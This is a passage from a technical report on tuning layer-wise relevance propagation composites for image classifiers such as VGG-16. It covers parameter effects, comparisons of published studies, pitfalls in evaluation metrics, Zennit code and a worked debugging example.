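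| Layer | Montavon's code | Simpler composite |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 3, 2 and 1 | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 |
| Pooling 5 | Proportional, with ε | Proportional |
| Convolutions 13, 12 and 11 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 rms | LRP-z+ |
| Pooling 4 | Proportional, with ε | Proportional |
| Convolutions 10, 9 and 8 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 rms | LRP-z+ |
| Pooling 3 | Proportional | Proportional |
| Convolutions 7, 6 and 5 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-z+ |
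| Pooling 2 | Proportional | Proportional |
| Convolutions 4 and 3 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-z+ |
| Pooling 1 | Proportional | Proportional |
| Convolution 2 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-z+ |
| Convolution 1 | zB | zB |

Here "rms" is the root mean square of all the sums in the layer. ε is scaled by the rms because a fixed ε may be huge in one layer and negligible in another. For a small dense network trained on MNIST, Montavon uses lower values of 0.1 rms for ε and 0.1 for γ.

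The `propagate` function from earlier needs only a different setting for each layer. In PyTorch's numbering, which also counts the ReLUs, Montavon's choices are:

    def setting(l):
        if l >= 31: return 0.0, 0.0       # dense layers: LRP-0
        if l >= 17: return 0.0, 0.25      # convolutions 8-13: LRP-ε
        return 0.25, 0.0                  # convolutions 2-7: LRP-γ

    gamma, e = setting(l)
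    change = lambda w: w + gamma * w.clamp(min=0)
    eps = 1e-9 + e * z.pow(2).mean().sqrt()

The last line uses the layer's sums, z, so it belongs inside the function, after the forward step. Montavon's code always adds a positive ε instead of matching the sign of the sum. This is safe in a ReLU network, because only active neurons have relevance and their sums are positive, but it is not safe with GELU.

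Montavon demonstrates this composite on a photograph of a castle, for which VGG-16 outputs logits of 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". The heatmap highlights the castle's outline. A traffic sign and a roof on the left receive negative relevance, which LRP-z+ cannot show.

### The effect of each parameter

| Raise this | Visible effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Faint background disappears, then the weaker parts of the object | Relevance is lost |
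| γ | Less speckle and less negative relevance | Opposing evidence fades |
| α (with β = α − 1) | More negative relevance, then noise | Absolute relevance grows at every layer |
| Number of low layers with the flat rule | A coarser, blurrier map | Fine detail no longer reflects the network |

The ε term can remove much of the relevance. With ε at 0.25 times the rms, a neuron whose sum equals the rms passes on 80 percent of its relevance, and one with a tenth of that sum passes on 29 percent. Montavon's composite applies this ε to six convolutions and two pooling layers. If every neuron passed on 80 percent, only 17 percent of the total would remain after these eight layers. A low layer total is therefore normal with this composite, so testing for software errors requires setting ε to zero first.

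Rao and colleagues tested how large γ needs to be on VGG19 and ResNet152. They used LRP-ε in the dense layers and zB in the first layer. In the other convolutional layers, they tried γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as LRP-z+, the limit for very large γ. When γ was 0.01 or less, the heatmaps were poor at locating the right photograph in a grid of four, especially when computed at the input pixels. Higher values located it well on both networks.

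The neuron from the first part of the report whose contributions of 2, 2 and −3.9 nearly cancel suggests why. It receives a relevance of 0.1, and its shares have the following total size:

| γ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | LRP-z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute shares | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A γ of 0.01 leaves most of the noise, while 0.25 removes about 90% of it and still gives the third input a negative share. The γ needed to suppress the noise depends on how closely contributions cancel in a given network, but 0.25 is a sensible first value and there is little reason to go below 0.1.

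### The first measurements

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites put more relevance on the object than single rules do. They ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, which often show several classes. Their measure is the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, and a second version corrects for the size of the box:

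    μ   = positive relevance in the box / positive relevance in the image
    μ_w = μ · (area of the image / area of the box)

If an object fills a fifth of the image and receives half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2.5. Spreading relevance evenly always gives a μ_w of 1.

The measure makes sense only if the networks use the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or everything else with the dataset's mean colour. Covering the object consistently lowered the score more than covering everything else. This supports the assumption on average, though not for each image.

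The composites in the table use LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, and two of them use the flat rule in the first layer.

| Rule | μ_w, Pascal VOC | μ, Pascal VOC | μ_w, ImageNet | μ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat | 2.72 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 0.69 |
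| Composite, α = 1, flat | 2.60 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 0.48 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| LRP-αβ everywhere, α = 2 | 1.84 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| LRP-z+ everywhere | 1.49 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 0.71 |
| Even spread | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

(The paper labels two ImageNet rows as LRP-αβ with α = 2. The one with 1.80 is almost certainly the composite without the flat rule, which would otherwise be missing.)

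On Pascal VOC, every composite beats every single rule by a wide margin. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods, but on ImageNet the composites with α = 1 only tie with LRP-αβ applied to every layer, and do slightly worse by the uncorrected measure. This fits with the main advantage of composites being that they tell classes apart, which images with one labelled class each hardly test.

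The best single rule also differs between the two networks. LRP-0 does better than LRP-z+ on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on VGG-16 to the network's depth, which is 21 layers compared with CaffeNet's 13. The images also differ between the two networks, so depth may not be the whole reason.

The flat rule helped with α = 2 but not with α = 1. One likely reason is that LRP-αβ with α = 2 can triple the absolute relevance in the first layer, which the flat rule avoids. The study did not test LRP-γ or the zB rule.

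### Searching a grid of settings

Different networks may need different composites. Pahde and colleagues compared two ready-made composites on four ImageNet networks after canonization. Both use LRP-ε in the dense layers. In the convolutions, one uses LRP-z+ (the first value in each cell) and the other uses LRP-αβ with α = 2 (the second value).

| Network | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Top pixels in the box (higher is better) | Relevance in the box (higher is better) | Change under small disturbances (lower is better) |
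|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.21, 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.21, 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.19, 0.28 |

The middle two columns both measure localization. "Relevance in the box" is the share of all relevance that falls inside the box. "Top pixels in the box" is how many of the n most relevant pixels lie inside the box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. On three of the four networks, which composite is better depends on which of these measures is used. Kohlbrenner and colleagues may therefore have preferred α = 2 partly because they measured a share of relevance.

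Pahde and colleagues then searched for better settings on VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the network into four groups (low, middle and high convolutional layers, and dense layers) and gave each group its own γ from the values 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. Trying every combination with and without canonization required 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations.

The γ in the lowest convolutions had by far the largest effect on how stable the heatmaps were under small disturbances. The γ in the dense layers had the largest effect on how much the heatmap changed with the class. High values in the lowest convolutions seemed to help on every measure. For the other groups of layers, the best setting depended on the measure, so no single composite was best. Each of the paper's curves averages over all settings of the other groups, so combining the best value from each curve may not give the best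 composite.

A grid of this size is practical because LRP is fast. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, computed 204 LRP heatmaps per second for VGG-16 on a graphics processor, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients. At that speed, computing heatmaps for 1,296 settings on 64 images takes about seven minutes, though pixel-flipping on the results takes much longer. Giving each of VGG-16's 16 trainable layers its own γ would produce 2.8 trillion combinations, far too many for a grid.

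### An evolutionary search

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz et al., 2025) replaces the grid with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. Each round, the algorithm draws 100 settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores their heatmaps, and moves the distribution towards the best settings. It also learns which parameters should change together. It runs for up to 300 rounds, trying up to 30,000 settings in total.

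The search uses one rule for the whole network but lets its parameter vary from layer to layer. For VGG-16, this means 16 values of α or 16 values of ε. Zhang and colleagues tuned them on 64 ImageNet images, separately for faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity to small disturbances, and reported these averages over the validation set:

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
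|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LRP-αβ | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Tuned LRP-ε | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LRP-0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

(LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered images, and Grad-CAM weights the last feature maps by their gradients.)

The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute correlation between the relevance of masked pixels and the network's output. No correlation can exceed 1, but the faithfulness column contains values above 1, so it must report some other quantity. If that quantity grows with the size of the relevances, as an unnormalized measure might, LRP-αβ could score higher simply because a higher α inflates them.

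Taking an absolute value is also a poor choice for LRP, because reversing the sign of every pixel would turn all the support into opposition without changing the score.

The other two columns, sensitivity and sparseness, have similar problems. The paper gives sensitivity a range of 0 to 1, but LRP-0 scores 1.16. The paper's sparseness formula divides the sum of absolute relevances by their Euclidean norm. A heatmap with a single relevant pixel would score 1, and an even spread over 224 by 224 pixels would score 224. Sparser maps would therefore score lower, and no map could score below 1. The reported values probably come from a different formula, such as the Gini index.

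Zhang and colleagues state that tuned LRP-αβ consistently surpassed the baselines on all metrics, but LIME has higher average faithfulness, with a very large spread between images. It is also odd that tuned LRP-ε scored lower than LRP-0. The search could choose values of ε close to zero, which make the two rules practically the same, so a successful search for faithfulness should have at least roughly matched LRP-0.

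Zhang and colleagues do not show whether 16 tuned values of α beat an untuned composite, which is the most important gap for a practitioner. The only other version of LRP in their table is LRP-0 on the whole network, which was already known to be noisy in VGG-16. They also tried to optimize composites and report that these were difficult to tune and did not consistently do better, but they give no figures. Their heatmaps do separate a French loaf from a wine bottle in the same photograph, but only after subtracting the average heatmap of all classes, so the separation may come more from the subtraction than from the tuning.

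### When a better score is not a better explanation

A heatmap can score well on each of these measures and still be worthless. One that highlights a single arbitrary pixel is as sparse as possible, and one with a bright blob in the centre scores well on localization if most objects are centred, as in ImageNet. LRP rules can't produce such extremes, but searching for the rules with the best scores can push the heatmaps towards them.

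Localization is the most dangerous target for tuning a composite, because a heatmap can score well by highlighting the object even when the classifier relies on something else. If a developer tuned a composite this way for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, the heatmaps would convincingly highlight the horses, and the developer would not discover that the classifier was using the tag.

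Sparseness can mislead in a subtler way. Zhang and colleagues tuned LRP-αβ for sparseness and got heatmaps that showed the outlines of objects. They suggest that the network may recognise objects by their contours. Tuning for faithfulness on the same network gave broad regions instead, so the outlines come at least partly from tuning for sparseness.

Even pixel-flipping can favour the wrong heatmap. In the experiments of Samek and colleagues, the score fell fastest at first when pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients. After 10 percent of the pixels were removed from a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, most of the network's evidence for the class was gone, but the dog still looked almost intact. The network was unusually sensitive to these pixels, so removing them created an adversarial example, an image altered just enough to make the network misclassify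 it. Removing pixels in the order given by LRP, or by a method that covers patches of the image, lowered the score more steadily until no evidence for the class was left.

The measures also have settings, such as the patch size and the colour that replaces removed pixels. Wickstrøm and others showed in 2024 that someone can manipulate an evaluation through these settings, because seemingly harmless changes may alter which explanation method scores best. They propose comparing methods by their rank across many settings. A researcher can have the same effect without intending to, by trying several patch sizes and reporting the most favourable one.

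Choosing the setting with the highest average score also overstates that score, because the highest average is partly due to chance. Suppose 1,296 settings are equally good, and scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 64 images, each setting's average has a standard error of 0.0125, and the highest of 1,296 independent averages would be about 0.04 too high. The real bias is smaller because the errors of similar settings are correlated, but removing it requires scoring the chosen setting on new images.

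Three precautions address most of this. The first is to hold out a set of images from the search and compare the chosen composite with an untuned one on them. The second is to use another measure that played no part in the search and preferably has a different weakness. Pixel-flipping with a different replacement is the minimum, and a planted cue that the network demonstrably uses is better. The third is to fix the composite and the measures' settings before looking at the case of interest, because the developer may otherwise be tempted to keep adjusting γ until the heatmap agrees with what they already believe.

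### Software

Zennit, a PyTorch package, offers composites by name. Pahde and colleagues used it for the two in their comparison. Its tutorial uses one called EpsilonPlusFlat, which has LRP-ε in the dense layers, LRP-z+ in the convolutions and the flat rule in the first layer:

    from zennit.attribution import Gradient
    from zennit.canonizers import SequentialMergeBatchNorm
    from zennit.composites import EpsilonPlusFlat

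    composite = EpsilonPlusFlat(canonizers=[SequentialMergeBatchNorm()])
    with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
        output, relevance = attributor(x, torch.eye(1000)c)

The last argument is 1 for class c and 0 for the others, so the relevance starts from 1 instead of the logit. This only rescales the heatmap, but it matters when checking layer totals.

Zhang and colleagues used Captum, which is also for PyTorch, for their LRP-0 baseline. Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran their VGG-16 experiments with iNNvestigate, which works with Keras and TensorFlow. Before relying on any of these packages, it is worth checking its latest release date and whether it supports the installed version of the deep learning library.

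Default settings differ between packages and can change with an update, so running the quick tests described earlier (comparing relevances with gradient × input, checking a single pooling window, and using the one-neuron network to test biases) is safer than relying on the documentation alone.

### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know why VGG-16 labels a particular photograph "sled dog". All numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

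She first puts that photograph aside and collects 200 other images for choosing the composite and 200 more for the final check. She decides to run pixel-flipping with blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then repeat it with inpainted patches. She will keep the simpler of two composites unless the other lowers the area under the curve by at least 0.02. For the visual tests, she uses a picture of a dog and a cat for which the network gives the dog a logit of 12.

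| Map | Symptom | Change | Test result, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. LRP-0 everywhere | Speckle | LRP-z+ in the hidden layers, zB in the first | Sum of absolute relevances at the pixels: 700, then 13 |
| 2 | Dots in shadows and highlights | Normalize the zB bounds | Pixels with negative relevance: 15%, then none |
| 3 | Same map for dog and cat | LRP-ε in the dense layers | Cosine similarity of the two maps: 0.999, then 0.58 |
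| 4 | Map jumps when the image shifts by one pixel | Proportional redistribution in the pooling layers | Relevance that changes after realignment: 60%, then 15% |

She changes one thing at a time, so that each result has one cause, and repeats the earlier tests after each step. Some negative relevance returns in map 4, this time on the cat. Passing positive relevance through the first layer alone still gives no negative pixels, so the bounds did not cause it.

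Map 5 has no obvious fault. On the first 200 images, its pixel-flipping area is 0.38 of the starting score, compared with 0.61 for map 1 and 0.66 for random orderings. Replacing LRP-z+ with LRP-γ at γ = 0.25 lowers the area to 0.37. This reduction of 0.01 is smaller than the 0.02 she requires, so she keeps LRP-z+. On the 200 held-out images, the area is 0.39 for LRP-z+ and 0.40 for LRP-γ, so the earlier advantage was probably chance. With inpainted patches, the area is 0.42 for LRP-z+ and 0.67 for random orderings, and the composite passes.

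She waits until now to explain the photograph she set aside. The heatmap puts a third of the positive relevance on the sled behind the dog, which looks wrong. The logit falls from 12 to 7.5 when she blurs the sled, and to 8 when she inpaints it with snow. Blurring an equally large patch of snow elsewhere lowers it only to 11.8. The network used the sled, so she accepts the heatmap and leaves the composite unchanged.
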